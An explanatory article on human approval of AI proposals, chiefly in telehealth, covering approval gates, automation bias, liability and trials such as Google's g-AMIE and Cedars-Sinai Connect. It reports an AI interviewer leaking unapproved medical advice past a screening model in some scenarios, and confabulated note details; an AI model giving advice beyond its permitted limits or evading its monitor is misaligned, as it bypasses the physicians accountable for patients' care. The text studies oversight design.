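# Human approval of AI proposals in medicine, finance and customer service

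## What a human approval requirement is and why some decisions have one

A human approval requirement is a rule that an action prepared by an AI system takes effect only after an authorised person approves it. Some clinics apply such a rule to diagnoses and prescriptions, some lenders to credit decisions, and some companies to refunds. To describe any of these rules, it is enough to know what the AI may do alone, what the person must do, what stops the action if the person does nothing, and what the evidence shows about the results.

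In a hypothetical telehealth case, a woman writes to an online clinic about pain when she urinates. An AI system asks her a dozen questions and drafts a reply saying that she probably has a bladder infection, should take an antibiotic for five days, and should go to an emergency department if she develops a fever or back pain. The draft is now in a clinician's queue and has not yet affected the patient.

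The draft is a *proposal*, which the AI prepares for a person to decide on and which has no effect by itself. The clinician makes the decision by accepting, correcting or refusing it. Execution comes last, when the clinic's software sends the message and passes the prescription to a pharmacy. The decision and the execution may be a single click, but they can go wrong separately. For example, a careless clinician can approve a bad draft, or faulty software can send the wrong version of a good one. The *approval gate* is between decision and execution, and an action cannot pass it until an authorised person has approved that action.

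The same example illustrates several other terms. A *bound approval* is valid only for the exact content the clinician saw, so a later change to the dose would cancel it. *Separation of duties*, a rule familiar from accounting, bars whoever prepares an action from also approving it, so a clinic that let the AI both draft and release the reply would break it. *Escalation* means handing a case from the AI to a person, or from one level of care to a more urgent one. If the woman has a kidney infection and needs a hospital today, the draft *undertriages* her by sending her to less urgent care than she needs. *Overtriage* is the opposite, and crowds emergency departments with people who could have stayed at home.

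### Checks before, after and around a decision

At an approval gate, a person checks the AI's proposed message before the patient reads it. In *retrospective review*, a person checks an action after it has taken effect. A medical director who reads fifty of yesterday's messages may find and correct a wrong antibiotic, and may spot a pattern that no single case would reveal, but by then the patient has taken the wrong drug for a day. A right of appeal also comes after the fact, and it requires the patient to suspect an error and have the energy to contest it. General supervision is looser still. A clinician sets the service's protocols, monitors its figures and can switch it off, but doesn't decide individual cases.

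"Human in the loop" is a common label for all of these arrangements, so it is a poor guide to what the human does. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which held a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies in November 2025, has a more exact scale for AI that adjusts drugs for high blood pressure. At level 2, the AI recommends a new dose and a clinician must approve it. At level 3, the AI follows an approved algorithm to tell the patient to change the dose, and clinicians step in only when a safety threshold is crossed. Clinicians are involved at both levels, but only level 2 has an approval gate. PHTI places most existing products at level 2 or at level 1, where the AI only displays information.

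Gates also differ in how hard they are to bypass. An *enforced gate* is built into the surrounding system, so it holds whatever the AI or a hurried worker does. In the example, the AI would have no access to the messaging system, and only a clinician's signed-in approval would release the reply. An *assumed gate* exists only as an instruction, a policy or an expectation, such as a line in the AI's prompt or a page in the staff handbook, and people or software can skip it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe an AI they built to interview patients while leaving all individual medical advice to a physician. They told the model to withhold such advice, but judged the instruction insufficient because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model tuned to be helpful may give one. So they added a second component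 that screens every reply before the patient sees it. That component is also an AI model and can miss things, so the interview's gate is somewhere between assumed and enforced.

An approval gate can be told apart from a retrospective review by what happens when nobody acts. A gate *fails closed* if it blocks the action when approval is missing, late or unreadable. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a time limit on each request. If the limit passes, the request should go to a second reviewer or a safe fallback, which is typically to block the operation. A clinic whose software sends the draft after 24 hours of silence has at best a retrospective review, even if its policy document calls it approval.

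Even a perfectly enforced approval requirement guarantees only that someone approved the proposal. It does not prevent *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, including when it is wrong. The usual statistic, the *agreement rate*, is the share of AI proposals that a reviewer accepts, and it does not detect this bias. A clinician who accepts 98 drafts out of 100 may have an excellent AI or may have stopped reading the drafts.

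### Reasons for a gate and what each one costs

The most obvious reason to require human approval is that a mistake could cause severe or irreversible harm. If an AI-drafted reply wrongly reassures a patient with a kidney infection, a correction the next morning may come too late, so a person has to check the reply before it is sent. The check also means that patients whose drafts were correct wait longer for their antibiotics. In urgent care, the delay can itself cause severe harm.

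A clinician may also know something that the AI's data lack, such as an allergy on record at another hospital. However, *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proves that, for decisions with a finite set of possible actions, consulting a person has value only if what the person knows could change the action. If a clinician knows a great deal about the patient but would prescribe the same antibiotic without that knowledge, consulting the clinician adds nothing to that decision. Finding the missing fact also costs money, mostly for clinicians' time. Clinics can save that time by showing the reviewer only the proposed action, without its reasoning or sources, but AWS lists this among the common mistakes that turn review into a formality.

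The law also reserves some acts for licensed people. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians. Its April 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI. Under the policy, physicians should be ready to give a rationale for following an AI recommendation and should document why they depart from one. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

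Requiring a clinician's approval limits access to care, because the number of licensed clinicians caps the number of approvals. About 120 million American adults have high blood pressure, and according to PHTI only one in four has it under control. Participants in its workshop argued that an autonomous AI should be compared with the care people actually get, which for many is poor care or none. If no clinician is free to review the AI's proposal, the patient is in effect refused treatment. A legal duty explains why an approval requirement exists, but not whether it does any good.

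Finally, people affected by a decision may have a right to an explanation. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points to the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic and significance of automated decisions that affect them. The FSMB likewise expects a physician to be able to explain a diagnosis and the treatment options independently of the AI. Preparing an explanation for every case takes a lot of work when most patients will never ask for one. Taken alone, this reason supports a good appeal process, with a competent person answering appeals, at least as well as it supports an approval requirement.

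### Augmenting quality and owning it

AI augments quality when it makes the work better, for example by leading to fewer wrong drugs, fuller notes or fewer forgotten questions. Owning quality means answering for whether the work was good enough. The *accountable decision-maker* is the named person or organisation that must answer for it.

On 2 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) reports that the company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. It describes the letter as the first in which the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing duties. The company had also distributed product without process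 validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably yields what it should. When investigators raised this, the company replied that the AI agent had not told it validation was required. The FDA did not accept that defence. According to the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, the agency required an authorised person from the company's quality unit to review and clear any AI output before it enters the quality system.

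If the agent had been better and had mentioned validation, the company would have had better records and might have avoided that violation. The company would still have been accountable for any remaining errors.

Who sets the standard, who checks the work and who answers for failure are separate questions. At Purolea, federal regulations set the standard, the quality unit should have checked the work, and the company answered for the failure. In the telehealth example, the profession and the clinic set the standard, while the clinician both checks the draft and answers for it. A better AI can take over much of the checking, for instance by reviewing another model's drafts, and can even change the standard. Berz, writing mainly about English law, argues that a doctor who disregards a tool's output may have to explain why, once doctors can interpret that output and a body such as NICE, which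 issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed the tool.

Greater accuracy alone does not change who is responsible for a decision. According to Berz, negligence depends on whether the clinician acted reasonably with the particular patient, and a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform that clinician. A tool that is more accurate on average can also do worse for patients who are barely represented in its training data. The advocacy group Public Citizen points out that no software application holds a medical licence. Shifting responsibility requires a statute, a contract, a licence or a court judgment.

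Many people think physicians should not bear sole responsibility for the AI output they approve. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) describes a physician who clicks "sign" on a note he mostly did not write, and asks who is accountable if the patient deteriorates that night. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* argues that giving physicians final responsibility poorly reflects modern medicine, and cites growing evidence that clinicians are ill prepared for the burden. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, call it increasingly inappropriate to hold physicians solely liable. Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require doctors to use machines that are demonstrably better than people at diagnosis. If the law requires a doctor to use the machine, and the doctor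 cannot tell when it is wrong, holding the doctor liable for its errors punishes someone who could not have prevented them, while the developer could at least repair the product.

There are also practical motives. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), the Institute of Medicine of Chicago's notice of a proposal to license clinical AI, links the shortage of clinicians to an urgent demand for systems that decide without case-by-case review. Participants in the PHTI workshop thought developers might have to take on liability for what such systems do.

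This is a serious argument, and it gets stronger as the AI improves relative to the reviewer. Its weak point is the shift of responsibility from clinician to developer, because a reform that released the clinician before it bound the developer would leave the patient with nobody to hold to account. In July 2026, Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) raised the concern that some AI vendors reserve broad contractual protections while harmed patients struggle to obtain the records they need. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, whom Medical Brief quotes, expects patients to have difficulty showing fault in an AI product's design or proving that it caused a poor outcome. The medical boards have reopened the subject. In May, FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) said that a new group would draft recommendations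 on regulating AI in medical practice.

### When a gate pays

Whether a gate does more good than harm is partly arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *L* the loss from an uncorrected error. Reviewers also damage good work, so let *s* be the share of right proposals that the reviewer spoils and *M* the loss from spoiling one. Let *c* be the cost of review and delay per case. The gate's expected gain per case is then

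e·d·L − (1 − e)·s·M − c

In simulated consultations that Vedadi and colleagues ran, the overseeing physicians' edits lowered the quality of the AI's diagnoses in 21.7% of scenarios.

In an invented example, 3% of proposals are wrong and each uncorrected error costs $5,000. Reviewers wrongly change 2% of the correct proposals, at $1,000 each, and each review costs $20. If reviewers correct 60% of the errors, they prevent an average of $90 of loss per case. Their wrong changes cost $19.40 and the review costs $20, so the approval requirement saves about $51 per case. If they correct only 20% of the errors, they prevent $30 of loss, and the requirement loses about $9 per case. It breaks even when they correct about 26%.

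A gate whose reviewers catch no errors loses money however high the stakes are. When *d* is zero, the first term is zero for any *L*, so the gate in this example loses $39.40 a case whether an error costs five thousand dollars or five million. Higher stakes can justify a gate with mediocre reviewers. Those who correct 20% of errors save more than they cost once an error costs more than about $6,600. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct, so even with reviewers who correct 60% of them, the gate loses money when the error rate falls below about 1.3%. That is a reason to reconsider the gate, but it does not settle who is responsible for the errors that remain.

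Lonkar (2026) reaches a similar rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, which shows that review beats immediate acceptance only when the probability that an output is correct falls below 1 − r − c/L, where *r* is the chance of an error remaining after review. If *r* is replaced with e(1 − d) + (1 − e)s, and a spoiled proposal causes as large a loss as an uncorrected error, this condition is the same as a positive gain in the formula above. American negligence law has an older, similar rule in Learned Hand's formula, B < PL, which requires a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm times the loss. Berz treats the formula as an aid to reasoning and warns that it can't be applied when nobody can estimate the inputs. For an approval gate, *d* is the input most likely to be missing, though experiments with AI-drafted patient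 replies have measured it.

The inputs also depend on one another. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked AI drafts containing planted defects. The reviewer caught none of them with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may follow a different curve, but spending more on review (*c*) still raises the correction rate (*d*). In the invented example, if a manager cuts review from $20 to $5 a case and the correction rate drops from 60% to 20%, the manager saves $15 a case but gives up $60 of prevented loss.

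An overall error rate of 3% may be 1% for most patients and 15% for a small group, so an approval requirement may lose money on the first group but be well worth having for the second. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, works out that when reviewers have time for only some cases, they should be sent those with the largest expected saving, stopping when the saving reaches zero. Review in that study helped only when reviewers' accuracy was above a break-even point, which was predicted to be about 93% and measured at between 90% and 95%. AWS also advises against reviewing everything, because reviewers who must approve everything start to rubber-stamp. It recommends letting read-only operations run without approval, asking one person to approve low-risk changes, and keeping stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages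 that leave the organisation.

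## A simulated telehealth trial in which an AI proposes and a physician authorises

Google researchers have built and tested something close to the hypothetical online clinic and its patient with a bladder infection. They began with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research chatbot that interviews patients and, in earlier simulated consultations, told them what was probably wrong and what to do about it. Vedadi and colleagues built a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but leaves all individual medical advice to a primary care physician.

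The researchers call this arrangement *asynchronous oversight* because the physician can review the interview later instead of being present for it. Live supervision takes far more of a doctor's time. For example, the telehealth platform Alan Health assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot, Mo, and the practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes, so the number of doctors on duty limits the number of conversations. Under asynchronous oversight, the AI can interview patients at any hour, and only the advice has to wait for a doctor.

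### What the AI may do alone and what the physician must do

g-AMIE may ask questions, summarise the answers and draft everything the physician will need. It may not give *individualised medical advice*, which Vedadi and colleagues define as either a diagnosis or a recommendation for management. A diagnosis counts if it is specific to the patient's situation and rests on an interpretation of the symptoms, medical history or test results. A recommendation counts if it is tailored to the patient's needs and health goals, whether it concerns a drug, a test, a referral, a change of habits or some other intervention. So the AI could explain what an endoscopy is, but could not tell this patient to have one.

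The interview has three phases. In the first, g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, how it developed, other symptoms and the patient's medical and personal history. Before each reply it updates a running summary, which it uses to choose the next question. It moves on once it has enough information for a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, or reaches a turn limit. In the second phase, it asks questions to tell those conditions apart and revises the list as the patient answers. In the third, it reads its summary back, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

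The second model, the guardrail agent, screens every reply. Its prompt defines individualised advice and gives examples. If the agent detects such advice, it rewrites the reply up to three times. This limit keeps the patient from waiting too long, but it also means the agent can run out of attempts.

To find out whether a model could recognise advice, the researchers had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The students' labels agreed 80% of the time. The researchers took the two students who agreed most as their standard, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model underlying g-AMIE, matched that standard on 96% of turns. A conversation averaged 13 turns, so even at 96% agreement there were many chances for error. The figure also combines missed advice with false alarms, and dropping the third student removed some of the disagreement that makes the task hard.

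When the interview ends, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts. *Subjective* is what the patient reports, *Objective* is measurements and examination findings, *Assessment* is the differential diagnosis with reasons, and *Plan* is what to do next. The agent writes the first two parts from the transcript, uses them to write the other two, and then drafts a message to the patient in plain language. An early mistake can therefore affect every later step. In one case the agent left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note, and then ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely because that symptom was missing.

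The physician reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and two possible messages on the right. Message A is the AI's draft, with the diagnosis and next steps. Message B is a fixed text that asks the patient for a follow-up consultation. The physician can edit everything except the transcript and message B, and chooses which message to send. If the physician does nothing, the patient receives no advice.

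### One patient's case

In one of the trial's scenarios, an actor plays Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain that gets worse after meals. She has vomited twice in the past week. When questioned, she adds that she fills up quickly and has lost two or three kilograms. She only occasionally takes omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, and she takes ibuprofen for headaches. Her father had stomach ulcers.

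The patient mentions the most important symptom last. When g-AMIE reads back its summary and asks whether it has missed anything, she says it hasn't asked about this, but her vomit looked as if it had coffee grounds in it. Such vomit usually contains partly digested blood. g-AMIE tells her that it can be a sign of something significant. When she asks whether it could be cancer, g-AMIE answers that it cannot provide a diagnosis and that a doctor will review her case and email her instructions.

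The ban on advice is a drawback in this case because the patient may be bleeding internally. Telling her when to go to hospital would be a recommendation tailored to her, so under the definition it must wait for the physician. Withholding advice until a physician approves it is the safe choice when the AI proposes a wrong prescription, but a poor one when a warning is overdue. Vedadi and colleagues measured the time physicians spent on each review, but for a patient like this one, the time a message waits in a real clinic's queue could matter more.

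The note lists a peptic ulcer as the most likely diagnosis, which is the scenario's correct answer. The plan is an urgent endoscopy, an acid-reducing drug twice a day and a referral to a specialist, which is sound only if the patient remains stable while she waits. The overseeing physician saw this problem and added a paragraph to the message telling her to go to her local hospital, without waiting for the outpatient tests, if the vomiting returned, and especially if she saw blood or had severe pain, a fever or jaundice. The physician then approved the edited message.

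Other gaps were harder to see. The lifestyle advice in the message covers spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen, which belongs to a class of painkillers that can cause ulcers and make them bleed. In the same scenario, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (the study pools the two professions) advised against that class of drug. That clinician also asked directly about blood in the stool or vomit, and learned that the patient had passed black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. The stools do not appear in g-AMIE's closing summary. A physician can check every line of a note against the transcript, but to find a symptom that the AI never asked about, the physician has to think of the question.

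The case Vedadi and colleagues use to illustrate the cockpit has a similar gap. Its note, a real output from the trial, does not mention that the patient's next steps might require admission to hospital. Even if every sentence on the screen were accurate, the patient would still be undertriaged. To catch the problem, the physician would have to consider a question the draft does not raise, which is whether the patient could safely be investigated as an outpatient. Human clinicians in the trial made such omissions too. Across their cases and g-AMIE's, raters found several missing escalations and few unnecessary ones.

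### The trial and its results

The trial used the format of an objective structured clinical examination, in which medical students and doctors show their skills on actors playing scripted patients. A specialist laboratory wrote 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to diagnose or manage on their own under British guidance, and the other half did not. The researchers chose harder-than-average cases so that oversight would be needed.

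Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians and 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants were also barred from giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases in the cockpit. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Then 19 independent physicians, who had the scenario's answer key, rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the overseers' decisions.

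Stutz and Harris (2025) report in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the actors, overseers and raters did not know whether the AI or a person had conducted an interview. Some of them may have guessed, however, because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
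| Interviews without individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Red-flag symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Whole process rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Red-flag symptoms are those that may point to a serious condition, and each scenario had ten. Even an excellent clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them, so 64.2% does not indicate poor performance. The figures for the most likely diagnosis come from an automated rater, also built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, though human raters ranked the groups' diagnoses in a similar order. According to the same automated rater, the AI's full differential diagnosis included the correct condition 91.7% of the time.

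The trial is weak evidence about whether the AI is better than clinicians, because none of the clinicians had trained for this way of working. Medical schools teach physicians to link their questions to possible diagnoses, and many physicians are used to sharing their conclusions with the patient. In the trial, they had to interview by typing and keep their conclusions to themselves. Stutz and Harris write that the workflow would probably underestimate clinicians' abilities significantly, and that nobody should take the results to mean that g-AMIE is superior to them. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had more years of practice and perhaps more familiarity with this style of interview, beat the early-career physicians on most measures, which also suggests that the trial underestimated what clinicians can do.

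### The ban on advice and the release of the message

g-AMIE has two safeguards, and they deserve different degrees of trust. The ban on advice during the interview depends on one model following its instructions and another catching its lapses. It leaked in a tenth of the scenarios, or 6 of 60. The release of the message depends on a physician's action, and no amount of pressure from a worried patient can bring it about.

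g-AMIE's leaks were mild. Raters did not judge any of its interviews to *definitely* contain individualised advice, but they did for 15% of the physicians' interviews and 5% of those by nurse practitioners and assistants. In a borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. By contrast, one physician ended a consultation about epilepsy drugs in pregnancy by ordering blood tests and telling the patient it was important to adjust the dose, before any overseer had seen the case.

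These percentages are also less certain than they look, because a single evaluator decided whether each interview contained advice, and the medical students' labels show how easily two people can differ on that. Even if the count were perfect, the patient would immediately read any advice that the guardrail agent missed, and the physician could discover it only afterwards in the transcript. At the trial's rate, a service that handled 1,000 interviews a day would have about 100 in which the patient had possibly received advice that no physician had approved. A better model might reduce that number to ten or one, but the screen would still not be an approval gate, because the physician would review any missed advice only after the patient had read it.

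Releasing the message has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. No message goes out without a physician's decision, but the trial's most awkward result concerns the quality of those decisions.

### What the physicians' edits did

The overseers approved 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but they reviewed the drafts carefully. Across all three groups, they judged that 40% of sections needed edits likely to matter clinically, and that half of g-AMIE's plans needed such edits. They added tests, raised the level of care and removed *confabulations*, details the model had made up or got wrong. They also cut a lot of text, often the AI's reasons for its differential diagnosis.

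Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseers' edits failed to improve g-AMIE's diagnosis in 93.3% of the 60 scenarios. The edits improved the diagnosis in 4 scenarios, made it worse in 13 (the 21.7% mentioned earlier) and left its rated quality unchanged in 43. The same overseers improved the diagnoses of the early-career physicians in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and assistants in 10.

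Raters judged only half of the overseers' final decisions on g-AMIE's cases to be appropriate. In 43.3% of scenarios, they thought the physician had edited the message wrongly, either by changing a draft that should have gone out as it was or by leaving in something that needed to change. In the other 6.7%, they thought the physician didn't have enough information and should have asked for another consultation.

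The approval rates reflect none of this. Overseers approved 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages and the same share of those from the nurse practitioners and assistants, although g-AMIE's most likely diagnosis was correct 18 percentage points more often. A message that ranks the wrong diagnosis first can still recommend the right tests, so some approvals of such messages were surely reasonable.

The raters' grades for the whole process give a rough estimate of how often overseers properly handled a serious error. Raters graded g-AMIE's process "poor" or worse in 12 of 60 scenarios (20%). "Poor" meant that the overseer failed to correct a clinically significant error, or that such an error was accompanied by a wrong decision. "Fair" meant that the overseer corrected a significant error and the decision was right. If the 68.3% in the table are the processes graded good or excellent, 7 scenarios remain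 for "fair", and overseers would have properly handled 7 of the 19 scenarios with a significant error, or 37%. This is a loose estimate of the correction rate *d* in the formula for when a gate is worthwhile, because some of the errors may have been the overseers' own, but it is far below the near-perfect checking people tend to imagine when they hear that a doctor reviews every case.

### Did review add little, or did the simulation understate the reviewers?

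On one reading, the physicians had little to add to the AI's diagnoses, which were already good, and their edits made them worse more often than better. Their edits did more good on the clinicians' drafts, which were weaker and left more room for improvement. Vedadi and colleagues are more cautious, writing in a heading that oversight "does not reliably improve composite performance".

The researchers offer several reasons for caution. Regression towards the mean could explain part of the pattern, because almost any change to a draft that starts near the top of the scale will lower its score. The overseers had no training in the task, and nobody had told them whether the imaginary patient was writing to a family practice or an emergency department, or which tests the clinic could order. In interviews after the trial, overseers said they wrote for several audiences at once, including the patient,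 the next clinician and the billing office, while the raters may have had only one of these in mind. Rating scales that doctors developed for notes written by people may also work badly on notes written by an AI.

The cockpit only let the overseers send a message or ask for a follow-up. In interviews, they asked for ways to call the patient, schedule tests or even send an ambulance. Some said that certain red flags would always require them to check for themselves. A doctor worried about coffee-ground vomit would normally phone the patient, which the trial made impossible.

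The scores also leave out some of the good that review did. The overseer's warning for Amy Zhang was probably the most valuable edit in her case, yet it did not improve the quality of the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues found that edits improved follow-up recommendations but worsened the choice of tests. They also report that overseers consistently corrected confabulations. Four rescued patients could easily outweigh thirteen slightly worse lists of diagnoses, but the trial did not weigh errors by the harm they would cause, so it can't show whether they did.

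The handicaps of the clinicians who conducted interviews make the AI look better by comparison, but they do not explain the awkward result, because they have no bearing on whether g-AMIE's drafts improved during the physician's review. Only the conditions of the review matter for that question, and in some respects these were favourable. The overseers had years of supervisory experience, harder cases than usual and a full transcript, and they knew they were in a study. Vedadi and colleagues, all employees of the company that funded the research, expect their results to be a lower bound on what such a system can achieve. Training might well help, but many clinics would skip it and also give physicians a queue of cases to review.

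The physicians in the simulation had no medical record, had never met the patient and could not examine anyone, so they had only the information g-AMIE had. The result therefore applies best to similar services, such as an online clinic that treats strangers by text chat, and less to a family doctor who remembers the patient's earlier illnesses.

Physicians can make good use of an AI's suggestions. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed clinical guidelines 50.5% of the time when working alone and 70.0% after reviewing an AI's recommendations. Across 200 scenarios, the quality grade of their plans rose in 51 and fell in 6. They also rejected bad advice. One physician, for example, refused to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. These results are compatible with the g-AMIE finding that overseers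 did no better than the AI's draft, at least on diagnosis, because a physician can do better with an AI's help without improving on the AI's own work. For an approval gate, the comparison with the AI's draft is the relevant one, because the alternative to the gate is to send the draft unreviewed.

### The physician's time

Overseeing g-AMIE took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Most of that saving must come from having the AI conduct the interview alone, since the review itself was slow. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were so wordy. The overseers also found editing mentally demanding, and complained in particular about the Subjective part of the note, which was often one large paragraph. Even so, they rated the experience of overseeing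 g-AMIE as fair or better in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for the physicians' cases and 75% for those of the nurse practitioners and assistants.

The 40% time saving comes from comparing two studies, and its baseline is a doctor typing to a patient, which few doctors normally do. The saving over a phone or video call could be smaller. There may be no saving at all when the AI only drafts and the physician must still verify everything. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found none in a study of three physicians and 24 cases. The physicians rated the AI's drafts about as good as their own reports, but the drafts saved them no time because each one still needed a full check.

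### Later work on AMIE

Google has since moved from text to voice and video. In April 2026, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli announced a research programme in *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*, in which an AI would see patients under a physician's clinical authority. As with g-AMIE's guardrail agent, one model supervises another: a "Planner" module checks whether the "Talker" stays within safe clinical limits.

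The trial tested the system in simulated video calls with 20 scenarios. Physicians did better than the AI overall, particularly at identifying red flags, although the AI matched or beat them in 68 of 140 areas of skill. In the g-AMIE trial, the AI had been much better than physicians at identifying red flags. The tasks differed, and the new scenarios were designed to require the clinician to look and listen, but the reversal supports the view that having to type, without being allowed to give advice, had held back the earlier physicians.

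By August the AI had caught up in video as well. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, compared a newer version of AMIE with ten primary care physicians over 100 scenarios. The AI's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of them and the physicians' in 77%. The researchers chose video partly because earlier text studies may have underestimated physicians, who are more used to phone and video calls. AMIE's lead in diagnosis is therefore not just a result of testing physicians by text. AMIE still made mistakes that a reviewer would need to catch. In one consultation it did not notice that the patient had moved the left knee when asked to move the right, and in others it failed to warn the patient about red flags. Nagda and colleagues do not consider the system ready for clinical use.

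Neither video study required a physician to approve the AI's output before it reached the patient, so neither shows whether overseers do better with stronger drafts or a better screen. AMIE has also been used with real patients in a Boston clinic, but with a different kind of oversight. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it if it met any of four set criteria.

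## Virtual urgent care where physicians see the AI's recommendations

Cedars-Sinai Connect is an online clinic that the Los Angeles hospital system Cedars-Sinai runs with the technology company K Health. A physician sees every patient by video before deciding, whereas the physicians who oversaw g-AMIE read about patients but never spoke to them.

The patient opens an app and describes the problem. In a structured chat, the AI asks about 25 questions over five minutes and combines the answers with data from the patient's health record. It then ranks the possible diagnoses and proposes prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals, which the physician can view in the record during the video visit. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a set of prediction models trained on past telehealth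 visits, with added rules based on clinical guidelines. The system therefore differs from AMIE, which is a large language model.

The AI may interview the patient on its own and show general information about conditions with similar symptoms. The physician must hold the visit, record a diagnosis and enter the orders, so the clinic orders nothing unless the physician acts. However, a Cedars-Sinai physician can treat the patient without ever looking at the AI's proposal, whereas a g-AMIE overseer had to deal with a draft before any message could go out.

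The AI also withholds some proposals when it is unsure how urgent a case is. It estimates the probability that the patient needs an emergency department, and when that probability is neither clearly low nor clearly high, it suggests only that the physician consider an emergency referral. This is meant to make the physician judge independently, rather than rely too heavily on the AI, in the cases where its predictions may help least. The AI may still list diagnoses when it is unsure what is causing a cough, as long as it is fairly sure that the patient doesn't need an emergency department.

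### How the AI's recommendations compared with the physicians' decisions

Zeltzer and colleagues started with 1,023 visits for acute symptoms in June and July 2024. They kept the 733 that involved respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, for which the AI had been accurate in earlier work. They then removed 94 visits with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI withheld its recommendations and 45 handled by a nonphysician clinician. The remaining 461 visits were less than half of the original sample and did not include the patients whose urgency was hardest for the AI to assess.

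The AI and the physician agreed fully in 56.8% of the 461 visits. Full agreement required the same type of diagnosis, the same drug and dose, the same tests and the same referrals. Experienced physicians rated the AI's and the physicians' decisions in all 199 visits with a disagreement and in a random 85 of the others, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole sample. The raters judged 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians' decisions. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful, but the margins of error overlap, so that difference could be due to chance.

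Raters favored the AI most strongly for urinary symptoms, preferring its recommendation in 40.8% of visits and the physician's in 9.2%. For example, physicians sometimes treated recurrent urinary infections without ordering a urine test. They also prescribed antibiotics for viral infections and missed warning signs such as eye pain in a patient who wore contact lenses. Physicians did better when the patient's story changed between the chat and the visit, or when they could see the problem on video, as with a burst blood vessel in the eye. They also avoided sending young, healthy patients with COVID-19 to an emergency department unnecessarily.

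The formula for when a gate helps can be applied to these ratings. Raters found about 64 of the AI's 461 recommendations inadequate or potentially harmful, and in about 40 of those visits the physician's decision was reasonable or optimal. If the physicians were correcting the AI, their correction rate *d* was about 62%, well above the rough 37% for g-AMIE's overseers. In the other 397 visits, where the AI's recommendation was reasonable or optimal, about 71 of the physicians' decisions were inadequate or potentially harmful. That would put *s*, the share of good proposals that reviewers spoil, at about 18%. If both kinds of error were equally serious, these physicians would have done more harm than good.

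All of this assumes that the physicians read the AI's recommendations, but they had to scroll down the page to see them, and the researchers did not know who had scrolled. If few physicians did, the study compared two separate opinions, and a more prominent display might have prevented many of the physicians' errors. If most did, they rejected a lot of good advice. Zeltzer and colleagues call their findings a conservative estimate of the AI's potential to improve care, which is plausible only if the physicians mostly missed the recommendations.

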